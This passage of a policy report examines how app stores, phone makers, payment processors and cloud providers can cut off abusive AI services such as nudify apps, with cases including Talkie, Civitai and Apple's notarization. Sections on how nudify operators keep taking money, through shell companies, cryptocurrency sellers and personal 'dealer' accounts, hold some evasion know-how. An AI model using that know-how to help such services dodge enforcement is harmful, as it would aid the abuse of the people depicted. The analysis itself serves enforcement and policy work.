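Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, and the Tech Transparency Project suggested that this income may be why they have not been more vigilant. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two companies' combined commission was at most about $35 million. Each company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so this amount seems too small to explain a deliberate policy of tolerating nudify apps.

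The commission is a more plausible motive when a popular app is mostly used for something else. The October apps had earned $3.9 billion, and a store has good commercial reasons to ask the developer of a large photo editor for a better filter instead of removing the app. That may also be better for lawful users, who keep the app. Stores also have an interest in advertising revenue. In April, researchers who searched Google Play for "AI NSFW" were shown Talkie as a sponsored result. The app would not make a woman topless but would put her in a bikini.

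Apple and Google usually act quickly once outsiders give them a list of apps. The stores may be able to find these apps themselves but not try hard enough, or their own checks may miss them. A better test would be whether the stores act more slowly against apps that earn them money than against similar apps that don't, but reports of removals seldom give the dates needed to compare them.

If an app stays listed because the app store has not looked for it or doesn't want to lose the income, fines or liability for the store could help. If the store has removed the app and people still use it through the website or installed copies, more pressure on the store achieves little, and the authority needs to turn to the service's host or payment processor. DeepSeek and Talkie continued to operate after removal, while most of the apps in the audits had never left the store.

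### The missing comparison group

None of these cases shows how many people a removal stopped from using a service. Comparing user numbers before and after a removal would not be enough, because bad publicity drives some people away and attracts others, and a new chatbot often loses users once the novelty wears off.

Talkie may allow a proper test of how much removal reduces use, because Apple removed it and Google did not. Suppose the number of users falls by 25 percent on iPhones and 10 percent on Android over three months. If both groups saw the same bad publicity, the removal would account for about 15 percentage points of the decline on iPhones. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the same method, difference-in-differences, to compare Italy with other countries.

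Researchers comparing Talkie's iPhone and Android users would have to count people who open its website on an iPhone, or they would mistake a switch to the website for a lost user. Talkie is particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico, and if the mix of phones differs among those countries, a school holiday or a new rival in one of them could affect the two groups differently. Comparing the groups within each country would remove most of that problem. The researchers would also have to separate new users from existing ones, since the removal should affect new users at once and existing ones only as they replace their phones.

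Researchers could study DeepSeek's absence from the Korean stores in a similar way, by comparing its use in South Korea with its use in nearby countries where the app remained available. Germany could serve as a comparison for Italy, since the notice there apparently led to no removal.

The reported cases probably make stores look weaker than they are. Journalists report removals of well-known apps, which are the most likely to have a website and loyal users. An obscure app may shut down after removal without anyone writing about it. Private threats of removal are even harder to count, because a threat that works leads to no removal and may never become public.

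The audits could also overstate the effect of the removals. The Tech Transparency Project recorded which listings disappeared, which measures the stores' response. At least one of the apps it tested also had a website, and a developer whose app disappeared could have sent customers to such a site or resubmitted the same product under another name. A more direct test of whether the removals worked would be to check which of the businesses behind the 58 listings that Apple and Google removed in January were still selling images six months later.

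## What control remains over sideloaded apps and web apps

An operator that loses its store listing can offer the same app for sideloading or run the service as a web app. Apple and Google also control the operating systems of most phones, which gives them another chance to stop a sideloaded app. They have much less control over a web app, where the host, the domain seller and the payment processor matter more.

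### iPhone apps from outside the App Store

In most countries Apple lets the public install iPhone apps only from the App Store, but competition laws have forced it to make exceptions in the European Union and Japan. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors, so people in the EU can also install apps from alternative stores, which Apple calls marketplaces, or directly from a developer's website. Japan has a similar law, but the arrangements in Apple's *Changes to iOS in Japan* cover only marketplaces, not downloads from a developer's website.

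Apple still takes part in every installation. According to Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union*, an app reaches a European iPhone in four steps:

1. The developer accepts extra terms for the EU. Developers who want to distribute from a website must also register its domain with Apple.
2. The developer submits the app for notarization, Apple's check and signing of apps that developers distribute outside its store. Apple uses both automated checks and human reviewers.
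3. Apple encrypts the app and adds a digital signature, which lets a phone confirm that Apple approved the file. The developer passes the signed file to a marketplace or puts it on the registered website.
4. The user approves the source in the phone's settings. The phone checks that nobody has altered the file, then installs it.

Apple can stop an app by refusing to notarize it or by withdrawing the developer's right to distribute outside the store. If Apple finds known malware in an app that people have already installed, Apple blocks new installations and the app no longer opens on their phones.

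Notarization covers less than App Store review. Apple checks that an app works, that its functions and costs are described accurately, and that it does not contain malware, promote physical harm or secretly collect private data. Apps in the App Store must also follow Apple's content and commerce policies, so an accurately described nudify app might pass notarization even though the App Store would reject it. In February 2025 the European marketplace AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, a pornography app that Apple had notarized, although Apple bans pornography from its own store.

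Apple leaves content rules and moderation for these apps to the marketplaces. To get a nudify app removed from a marketplace, an authority would have to press the operator or persuade Apple to use powers that Apple describes mainly as security measures. The authority might also ask Apple for evidence about the app's business. In Japan, developers must report digital sales in marketplace apps to Apple and pay a 5 percent commission, so Apple should know roughly what such an app earns.

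### An app that Apple cut off

Apple has used these powers against an app it had earlier allowed. iTorrent is a BitTorrent file-sharing app, a type that Apple has historically banned from the App Store. AltStore PAL had offered it in the EU for about a year when, in July 2025, users found they could no longer download it. According to TorrentFreak's *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client*, Apple had withdrawn the developer's right to distribute outside the App Store and had not told him. AltStore PAL did not know the reason either and could not restore the app.

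In late August, Apple told TorrentFreak that it had removed the app's notarization to comply with sanctions rules. The developer lived in Malta but reportedly had a Russian developer account. The case is good evidence that Apple can cut off an app in every alternative store at once, for reasons unrelated to malware. Users complained about new downloads, so the case does not show what happened to copies already on their phones.

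Apple can also disable installed copies of an app. Companies can distribute private apps to their employees with a special signing certificate from Apple. Facebook used its certificate to give the public an app that collected data about their phone use, and Apple revoked the certificate in January 2019. Revoking a certificate disables every app that relies on it, so Facebook's internal iPhone apps also stopped working until Apple restored the certificate the next day.

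Apple's control in Europe could weaken if regulators decide that notarization itself breaks the law. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2025) contributed to a complaint by civil-society groups asking the European Commission to enforce the DMA against Apple. The foundation argues that notarization is illegal because users should be free to choose their apps and stores. If the Commission agreed, Apple might have to allow apps it had never checked.

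### Installing an app file on Android

Android phones have long allowed sideloading without the phone maker's approval. The user downloads the app as a file called an APK, allows the browser to install apps, and opens the file.

Google's scanner, Play Protect, checks apps on the phone whatever their source, as European Pirate Party (2026) notes in a paper opposing Google's new rules for developers. It can detect and remove malicious apps. But it looks for software that harms the phone's owner, for example by stealing passwords, and a nudify app mainly harms the people in the photographs. Google does not seem to use the scanner against every app that breaks its store's rules, since apps in the Tech Transparency Project's October audit still worked on the test phones after the stores had removed them.

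### Google's identity check for developers

Under a plan Google announced in August 2025, an app will install normally on a certified Android phone only if a developer with a verified identity has registered it. Certified phones, which Google has approved to run its apps and services, make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to TechSpot.

To register an app, the developer gives Google proof of identity and the app's package name, a unique label such as a company's web address written backward. The developer also supplies a copy of the app signed with a private digital key to prove that they own the app. The phone can then check whether an app matches a registered one.

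Android's developer verification rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps from participating stores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reported that Google will extend the rule to all countries from January 2027. It will first cover apps from seven distributors (Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo), then spread to every source over several months. In December 2026 the rule therefore does not yet apply to APKs downloaded from a website, even in the first four countries.

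Google's *Android developer verification* describes three ways to distribute an app once the rule applies:

| Route | Identity check | Fee | Reach | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Yes | $25 | Unlimited | Installs the app as before |
| Limited distribution | No | None | Up to 50 devices | Accepts an invitation from the developer |
| Unregistered app | No | None | Unlimited, except in stores that require verification | Changes a phone setting, with a one-day wait |

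Google meant the limited route for students and hobbyists, and in 2026 it raised the maximum number of devices from 20 to 50. A commercial AI service would need to reach far more devices, so it would have to identify itself or ask its customers to change their phone settings.

Google's "advanced flow" lets users allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, after they confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The delay is meant to interrupt scammers who talk victims through an installation by phone. Someone who wants a nudify app is not under that kind of pressure, but the wait may still discourage casual users. People who choose to allow unregistered apps indefinitely will go through this process only once.

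Google's *Frequently asked questions* lists several other exemptions. Developers can still install apps from a computer with Android's testing tool, and companies can install their own apps on phones they manage. The checks also do not run in countries under comprehensive sanctions, because Google cannot legally deal with developers there.

Existing copies of an unregistered app will not get updates unless the user has turned on the advanced flow. A chatbot or image generator could keep working without updates for some time because the model runs on the operator's servers. The operator would eventually have trouble if it needed to change the app itself.

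### Whether the identity check would stop abusive AI apps

Google's main argument for the check is that developers of harmful apps come back under new names after a removal. An operator that registers apps in bulk, like the one behind the disguised nudify apps that WIRED described, would need a new verified identity after each ban.

To set up a new identity, a company needs a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain. If Google needed 30 days to find and ban each new company, an operator with no spare company would be unable to offer normal installations for up to 28 days out of every 58, or 48 percent of the time. An operator that registered several companies in advance would lose almost no time. Individuals do not need the number.

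The check also collects no information about an app's content or functions, according to Google, so a nudify app with an identified owner could still register. For the check to work against such apps, Google would have to ban their developers for reasons other than malware, but it has presented the program as a defense against malware and scams.

Google supports its case with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. The comparison supports checking apps for malware, but it has little relevance to apps that work exactly as their users want.

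Google says more than 99 percent of Android app installations already involve registered apps, so most people should notice no change. Registration was easy for most developers, and would probably be easy for many nudify operators willing to give a name. It may help against them mainly because police or a court could ask Google who owns the app.

### Objections from independent developers and stores

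F-Droid, an alternative store for free and open-source Android apps, has said the rule would end the project in its present form. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the store argues it cannot register apps on behalf of their authors or force volunteers to register with Google. Google has since published a guide for registering apps from open-source stores, but app authors still have to identify themselves or ask users to go through the advanced flow.

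In February 2026 more than 40 organizations, including the VPN company Proton and the Tor Project, signed an open letter objecting to Google's control over apps outside its own store. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* reported their concern that Google could disable any app, no matter how people had obtained it.

The campaign Keep Android Open points out that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without releasing a new version of Android. Google could therefore make the flow harder to use, or remove it, on phones that people already own. Authorities could press Google to do this in response to abusive apps, but the change would affect every unregistered app.

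EFF warns that "when you set up a gate, you invite authorities to use it". It cites ICEBlock, an app for reporting the location of US immigration agents, which Apple removed at least partly in response to government threats. Google soon afterwards voluntarily removed similar apps from its own store. EFF also fears that governments will demand the identities of people who make VPNs or apps for dissidents. Kreimer raised the same concern about intermediaries, but the check would extend it to developers who had deliberately avoided Google's store.

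The check could still work against abusive apps, but these objections suggest that it might be the wrong tool for removing a few hundred of them. Much of the burden would fall on volunteers and dissidents, and a careful operator could register a company. The European Pirate Party accepts that sideloaded malware harms people but wants Google to strengthen Play Protect instead.

### How a website becomes an app

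A PWA reaches the home screen without a developer account, a signature from Apple or a store review:

1. The operator registers a domain, rents a host and obtains a security certificate so that browsers can connect to the site over an encrypted link.
2. The operator adds a manifest, a small file that gives the app's name, icon and opening page. Recent iPhones can open any site as a web app even without a manifest.
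3. The operator may also add a service worker, a script that the browser keeps on the phone so that the app can load without a connection or receive notifications.
4. The user opens the site and chooses to install it or add it to the home screen.
5. When the user taps the icon, the site opens in its own window, without the browser's address bar. It still runs on the browser's software and loads from the operator's host.

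Google has a small part in installing web apps on Android, because Chrome asks a Google server to build an app package for the site. If Google refused, the user could still save an ordinary shortcut.

### Who can still stop a web app

Chrome and several other browsers show a full-page warning before opening a site on Google's list of dangerous websites, but users can usually continue past the warning. The list covers fraud, malware and similar threats, not sexual deepfakes.

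A domain registrar can suspend a domain, which stops the address from working worldwide. A VPN does not get around this, though it can get around internet providers blocking the site's name in one country. An installed web app also depends on its domain, because its icon opens a fixed address. If the operator moves to a new domain and cannot redirect the old one, every installed icon stops working and users have to find and install the new site.

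A domain suspension might hurt a web app more than a sideloaded app, which doesn't have to depend on the operator's public web address. But a nudify site that gets most of its visitors through an ordinary browser would lose little if only its web app icons stopped working.

The host, CDN and payment processor can act against a web app just as they can against any other site.

| Channel | Approval before installation | What the phone maker can do to one app |
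|---|---|---|
| Marketplace on an iPhone, EU or Japan | Apple notarizes the app and authorizes the marketplace | Block new installations, and disable copies that contain known malware |
| Developer's website on an iPhone, EU | Apple notarizes the app and authorizes the developer | The same |
| Direct download on Android, December 2026 | None | Block or remove it if the scanner finds it harmful |
| Direct download on Android, once the new rule applies | Google verifies the developer, unless the user allows unregistered apps | Also refuse normal installation |
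| Web app | None | Little beyond a browser warning |

### Apple's attempt to drop web apps in Europe

Apple showed in 2024 that a phone maker can withdraw support for web apps as a whole. In February, people testing iOS 17.4 in the EU found that web apps on their home screens now opened as ordinary browser pages, without their own windows or the ability to send notifications.

Apple confirmed that the change was deliberate. The DMA required Apple to allow browsers that use engines other than its own WebKit, the software that displays web pages on iPhones. Apple argued that web apps running on other engines would create security risks, and that designing a safe way to support them was impractical because few people used web apps.

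Developers protested, and the European Commission began asking questions. On March 1 Apple said it would keep home-screen web apps in the EU after all, but only if they ran on WebKit. It released iOS 17.4 a few days later.

The episode is weak evidence that Apple could use this power against an abusive service. The change would have affected every web app in the EU, and the sites would still have opened in a browser. If a regulator asked Apple to repeat it, the change would disrupt thousands of lawful sites, while a nudify operator would lose little more than an icon and some notifications.

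### What the operator gives up

An AI service loses relatively little by moving to the web, because the phone only has to send text or pictures and display the result, which a browser can do. On iPhones, a web app cannot use some hardware, such as Bluetooth, and can send notifications only after the user has added the app to the home screen. These limits matter more to a fitness app than to a chatbot or image generator.

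Losing the store's search results, charts and recommendations probably matters more, because the operator has to find new customers through search engines, advertisements or links on other sites. The operator also loses a payment method that many customers have already set up, but avoids the store's commission.

Similarly, Apple says that its parental controls over purchases do not work in sideloaded iPhone apps, and that it cannot help users of those apps with refunds or subscriptions. Moving an app out of the App Store can therefore remove some protection for children, even when Apple has checked the app.

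### TikTok and Fortnite outside the stores

TikTok offered a direct download after losing its app store listings. In January 2025 a US law took effect that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok while the Chinese company ByteDance controlled it. TikTok shut down its American service on January 18 and restored it the next day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google removed the app and did not bring it back until February 13.

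Many of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users noticed little during those weeks, because the copies they had already installed kept working. On February 7, TikTok began offering its Android app for download from its own website. iPhone users had no equivalent because American law did not require Apple to allow one, but they could use TikTok in a browser.

Direct download was the only official way for new American users to get TikTok's Android app for just six days, until Google restored the listing. TikTok does not appear to have published how many people installed it that way, so the case cannot show how well a sideloaded app replaces a store listing over months. The shutdown of TikTok's own service cut off everyone at once, while removal from the stores left most users connected.

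Epic Games released the Android version of its online game Fortnite through its own website in August 2018 instead of Google Play, and reported that more than 15 million people installed it within three weeks. A famous product can evidently reach a large audience by sideloading. But in April 2020 Epic moved the game to Google Play, complaining that Android's repeated security warnings put apps from other sources at a disadvantage.

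Apple and Google removed Fortnite from their app stores in August 2020 after Epic added its own payment system. Installed iPhone copies kept working but received no updates. A few weeks later, Epic told a court that the game's daily users on iPhones and iPads had fallen by more than 60 percent. Epic was suing Apple and had reason to emphasize the damage. Fortnite players also needed the latest version to play with people on other devices. A chatbot's operator can improve the model on its own servers without updating the app, so a chatbot removed from the app stores would probably lose users more slowly.

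No comparable figures exist for AI services. DeepSeek and Talkie already had websites when they lost store listings, and neither company appears to have published how many customers switched to its website. The commercial nudify sites show that an AI service can attract a large audience on the web, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's visitor figures do not separate people who came after a store removed an app from people who had always used the web.

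## Paid AI services that lost card processing or hosting

An AI service that leaves the app stores for the web has to arrange its own payments, and it still needs a host. In theory, a card account should be harder to replace than a host. The best-documented case is Civitai, an AI model repository, which lost a cloud provider in December 2023 and its card payments in May 2025. Most of the evidence on nudify sites comes from surveys that record which companies' services appear on their pages.

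### How a card payment works

When someone buys $10 of credits on a website, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The customer, or cardholder, enters a card number on the site's checkout page.
2. The site, which is the merchant, sends the payment request to its acquirer, often through a processor that handles the technical work.
3. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the issuing bank, the bank that gave the customer the card.
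4. The issuing bank checks the account and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment. The answer returns along the same route within seconds.
5. Over the next few days the issuing bank pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the merchant. Each company along the way takes a fee.

An issuing bank can refuse only its own customers' payments, and a customer can sometimes get the refusal lifted. WishTender, an online gifting service with a US acquirer, tells users that some banks, especially those outside the United States, decline its payments and that calling the bank can solve the problem.

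An acquirer can close a merchant's account, and the merchant then can't take card payments from anyone until it finds another acquirer. Many small merchants have no acquirer of their own. They use a payment company such as Stripe or Square, which accepts cards for many merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer and can drop any of them. The card network doesn't usually deal with merchants, but it can fine an acquirer or forbid it to serve a type of business.

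Acquirers also have a financial reason to avoid some merchants. A customer can ask the issuing bank to reverse a payment, and if the merchant has disappeared or can't pay, the acquirer bears the loss. Payment companies treat businesses with many such disputes as high-risk, charge them more and drop them sooner. Sellers of adult content have long been in this group.

Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts acquirers have closed for reasons such as fraud or breaking the network's rules. Acquirers check new applicants against the list, and entries stay on it for five years. The list works much like the "hot list" that Mann and Belzley proposed.

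### Civitai's dispute with its card processor

Civitai hosts model files and sells image generation. By November 2024, it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Users buy a site currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the dollar, and spend it on generating images and on bounties, which are paid requests for a particular model or image.

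Civitai needed this income. Its accounts for 2024 list $267,500 for payment processing, software licenses and similar costs, or 5.12 percent of its spending. Total spending was therefore about $5.2 million, roughly as much as the company had raised from investors since it began in 2022.

Civitai had changed payment companies before without much trouble. When it moved to Paddle in August 2024, it told customers that most of them would not have to re-enter their card details. It dropped some payment methods, such as Cash App, and added others, such as PayPal. Switching is fairly easy when another company is ready to take over.

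In April 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It also stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, from the technology news site 404 Media.

These changes did not satisfy the processor. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would stop service that Friday. The processor withdrew a day early, without warning. Civitai blamed payment companies that class generative-AI sites as high-risk, particularly when users can post adult material, even if it is legal and moderated. The processor does not appear to have published its reasons.

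After Civitai's content bans failed to save its card payments, some users asked why it didn't reverse them. Civitai replied that specialist processors required the new rules before they would even start talks, and that dropping the rules would end any chance of taking cards again. On May 22, the day its old processor left, Civitai announced a further ban on models and images of real people. *Policy Update* (2025) described this ban as a requirement for continuing the talks. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe as reasons for the ban.

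### How Civitai replaced its card payments

Civitai prepared for the cut-off by selling a year's membership in advance and offering large packs of Buzz. It planned to accept cryptocurrency within a week and direct bank transfers from US customers the week after. It hoped to take cards again the next month.

The interruption still meant that monthly members could not renew by card, so their accounts would drop to the free level unless they switched to an annual plan in time. Civitai expected to pay creators a little less in June because its creator fund depended on the previous month's revenue. It also said it had enough money to operate for months, which a smaller site might not have had.

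Civitai later got card payments back for part of its business. It turned Civitai Green, a version of the site that hid adult material, into a separate platform with its own currency and card payments. On the main site, users needed Yellow Buzz, the kind that the 2024 accounts counted as revenue, to make adult images, because they could spend Blue Buzz only on safe-for-work images. Civitai presented card payments as an advantage of Civitai Green, which suggests that the main site still had no card payments or only limited ones.

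Civitai was still operating 18 months after the cut-off. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), its update for November 13 to 20, 2026 added image search, paid creator services and new tools for training models. The company does not appear to have published its revenue since the 2024 accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much income it lost or how much it now receives in cryptocurrency.

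Civitai stayed available after it lost card processing, but it changed its rules before the cut-off to try to keep its card account and again afterward to get a new one. An operator that sells only nudified pictures could not make such changes and still have something to sell.

At least one competitor that Civitai's users could have moved to was under the same pressure. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and making images, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The theory predicts this where every acquirer depends on a few card networks. A regulator that persuaded one host to drop Civitai would have had no such effect on Tensor.Art.

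### How nudify sites take money

Dedicated nudify sites have adapted in several ways, most of which make them depend on another supplier that can cut them off. One is to have a separate company hold the card account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one of the busiest sites uses one company to collect customers' money and another to provide the service. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked four well-known nudify sites to a single, loosely affiliated network and traced its finances. An acquirer that looked at only one of the companies might see nothing wrong.

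Another method uses an intermediary that sells cryptocurrency. The customer fills in a familiar card form, but the payment buys cryptocurrency, which then goes to the nudify site. The issuing bank sees a payment to the intermediary and may never learn what the customer bought. Lakatos found that some sites accepted cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

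Some sites also accept cryptocurrency directly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue detected references to it on 24 of the 181 sites it studied, 20 of which displayed a wallet address, which works like an account number. The true figure is probably higher, because some processors create a new address for each sale, which an automated scan would miss.

One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and also takes ordinary money through people it calls dealers. Customers pay a dealer through apps such as Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer passes the money on, presumably after taking a share. The site advertised for dealers on a public Google form, promising $1,000 to $5,000 a month. A bank or app that noticed many small payments from strangers could close a dealer's account, but the site would lose only one of its payment routes.

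Telegram Stars are most important to nudify bots, automated accounts that make the images inside Telegram. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified at least 36 of them. Many accept only Stars or other in-app payments, so customers don't have to give card details to a bot they may not trust. Telegram could stop these payments without a bank's help.

Retailer gift cards are another possible replacement. Openbucks' *Customer Support* describes a service that lets online merchants accept cash and store gift cards from people who don't use bank cards online. The service has more than 67,000 places to pay in the United States. The Institute's list of payment companies on nudify sites does not include Openbucks, so there is no sign that these sites use it.

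| Replacement for a card account | Who can still cut it off | What the operator is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Account in another company's name | Acquirer, card network | Money that the bank holds back if it closes the account |
| Card payment through a cryptocurrency seller | That seller, its acquirer | Fees, and customers who won't complete the seller's checks |
| Cryptocurrency sent directly | Exchanges where the operator converts it to cash | Customers who own no cryptocurrency |
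| Dealers with personal accounts | Payment apps | The dealers' share, and customers who distrust strangers |
| Telegram Stars | Telegram, and Apple or Google for Stars they sell | Commission, and any independence from Telegram |
| Retailer gift cards | The company that processes the cards | Customers who won't go and buy one |

The most important factor is how many customers accept the new payment method. Suppose a site sells $100,000 of credits a month by card. If 40 percent of its buyers will use cryptocurrency, the operator keeps $38,000 after a 5 percent fee, compared with $76,000 if 80 percent will use it. No published study appears to have measured this share for an AI service. Some Telegram bots offer a discount for cryptocurrency, so at least some operators think customers need an incentive to use it.

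### What the audits found

In July 2025 the publication Indicator released the most detailed estimate of what nudify sites earn, up to about $36 million a year for 85 sites combined. The estimate came from the audit in which Lakatos traced the sites' suppliers by inspecting source code and using data from outside companies. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* also reported the figure.

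The revenue estimate is uncertain because outsiders can estimate how many people visit a site but not how many of them pay. One large site's claim suggests that millions of dollars is the right order of magnitude. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the site claims to have paid affiliates, people who bring in customers, over $2.6 million in commissions of up to 40 percent of each sale. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, though the site doesn't say over what period and has an obvious reason to exaggerate when recruiting affiliates.

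No later audit appears to have rechecked the same 85 sites. The closest audit is Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), which followed ten of the largest in December. The ten sites together had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months. One of the best-known sites had 1.98 million visits at its main address, more than double that address's monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Five of the ten used Cloudflare, and six let customers sign in with Google.

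The December figures don't suggest that the first audit led suppliers to abandon the largest sites. But ten sites are too few to measure a change across the market, and an audit of only the busiest sites will miss those that lost a supplier and shrank or closed. The Institute's 2026 survey can't fill this gap because it used its own list of sites. A proper recheck would return to all 85 addresses and record which sites had closed, changed suppliers or moved to another address.

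Indicator also found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and its December report. A site that gained enough new customers from such ads could lose some buyers each time it changed its payment method and still grow.

### The attorneys general's letter

In August 2025, 47 US state attorneys general wrote to large payment companies, asking them to refuse service to sellers of tools or content for making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. In a similar letter, they asked search engines to limit access to such tools. Compliance was voluntary, and the letters imposed no penalty on companies that did nothing.

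No payment company appears to have announced a change in response. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed sites in March 2026, it still found references to Stripe on at least 25 of them, and it also found references to Square and PayPal. These references don't show that the companies knowingly served the sites. Some companies may have closed accounts without saying so, and a site might keep displaying their logos to look trustworthy.

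The letter gave payment companies a reason to look for nudify sites but left the search to them, whereas the campaign against counterfeit software used test purchases to do it for them. If an attorney general's office made test purchases from nudify sites, the payment record would often lead to a cryptocurrency seller instead of the site. That would still be useful, since one seller may collect money for many sites.

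Ding and colleagues count the attorneys general's letters among many separate efforts, including state laws, lawsuits against individual apps and campaigns against websites. They argue that these efforts don't build on one another because each targets a different technology and uses different terms. Payments fit this argument well, because a site can switch between cards and Telegram Stars if only the card companies or only Telegram acts against it.

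### The objection that card companies suppress lawful content

Pressure on payment companies can also remove legal material. The best-known example came in July 2025, after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop handling sales of games that depict rape and incest. Valve, which owns the large PC game store Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sex games. Itch.io, a smaller store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search, including those without the themes in the complaint, while it reviewed them.

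Mastercard responded that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve said that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their banks instead of to Valve, and that the processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule on transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because Mastercard wrote a broad rule, the processors interpreted it cautiously, and the store removed more than anyone had specifically demanded. Developers had no obvious place to appeal.

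Similar rules have affected Fansly, a site where people sell access to their own pictures and videos (404 Media, *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*).

The site Fansly effectively banned furries, who are fans of human-like animal characters, because payment processors classed "some anthropomorphic content as simulated bestiality". Most furries condemn bestiality.

Civitai's bounties suggest that a rule against all adult content would catch a lot of lawful material, including many requests for fictional characters. Ghosh and colleagues studied 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and classed 43 percent as adult, using the site's own ratings. Only 323 of all the bounties, about 7 percent, asked for depictions of real people. These figures probably understate the abuse, because someone can request a harmless-looking model of a real woman and later use it to make sexual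 images.

Supporters of the restrictions reply that payment companies bear some of the legal and financial risk and, as private businesses, have the right to decline sales they find harmful. This reply is weaker for card networks than for most businesses, because a merchant that loses access to Visa and Mastercard has few other ways to sell to ordinary customers.

The objection is much weaker for a site built to make fake nude images of people without their consent. A payment company could avoid most of the harm to lawful sellers by acting against particular merchants based on evidence of what they sell, as brand owners did with counterfeit software. Checking merchants individually costs more than banning a whole category, which is probably why processors prefer broad rules.

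Broad rules may also be harder to sustain. Gamers organized mass complaints to Visa and Mastercard over the Steam removals, and itch.io soon began restoring its free adult games to search. In August 2025 President Trump ordered US bank regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

### Losing a cloud provider

Civitai suffered less visible harm when it lost a supplier earlier. In December 2023 the cloud company OctoML, which ran image generation for Civitai, stopped working with it after reports that people were using the site to make images that might amount to child pornography. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai looked for another provider and told its millions of users to complain to OctoML. Less than a year later, Civitai was attracting at least 12 million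 visitors a month. Civitai was growing quickly in 2024, which makes the two cases hard to compare, but they fit the expectation that computing power is easier to replace than a card account.

MrDeepfakes is a counterexample, because it closed for good when a critical service provider withdrew. Its operator never identified the provider, which may not have been a host. The operator may also have already wanted to stop.

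### Cloud providers as a check on AI developers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies police their customers more systematically. It argues that the most advanced AI systems need data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, which most developers rent, so a regulator could reach many developers through a small number of companies. Airlines and banks already do similar work when they check identities, keep records and turn people away.

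Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers. Providers would protect models and data from theft, keep records of how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who break the rules. The last role includes refusing to run an unlicensed model and shutting down a system that behaves dangerously.

Providers already bill customers for computing time and can see how hard their chips are working. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to estimate how much computing power a job has used and to tell whether it is training a new model or running a finished one. It does not show what data the customer trained on or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. To check these things, a provider would need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove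 such facts without revealing anything else.

This approach suits the largest AI developers but is a poor fit for nudify sites. The proposal concerns customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. A nudify site typically sends small jobs to a free image model, and a provider would usually learn of it only through a complaint.

Resellers add to the difficulty because a company can rent a large amount of computing power and resell it in small pieces, so the cloud provider knows the reseller but not its customers. Other companies run models themselves and sell access to them. Heim and colleagues don't count these companies as compute providers. A nudify site that sends its pictures to one of them may have no cloud account for the model.

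Customers can also move their AI work to countries with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. They warn that customers may disguise their work to avoid detection. Some of the largest AI developers own their data centers, so no separate company can cut them off. The proposal would apply the same duties to these developers, but they would then be checking themselves.

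### Whether cloud companies must identify their customers

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have put the rule into force by December 2026. American cloud companies still collect names and billing details for their own purposes, and they must refuse customers under US sanctions.

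The proposed rule would have covered only foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American developers working at the largest scale. Neither version would have reached many nudify sites. Identity checks might also reveal little about the sites' owners. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it surveyed, in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and found none registered in a single country with transparent ownership.

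The Institute found nine domains on one internet address, all with the same site icon, and another ten on a single address at the web host Vercel. A host that investigated a complaint about one of these sites could use information it already has to check the others and, if they broke its rules, close them together. The operator would have to move all the sites at once, and a new host that received a list of them could refuse them.

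## What happened to model files after repositories removed them

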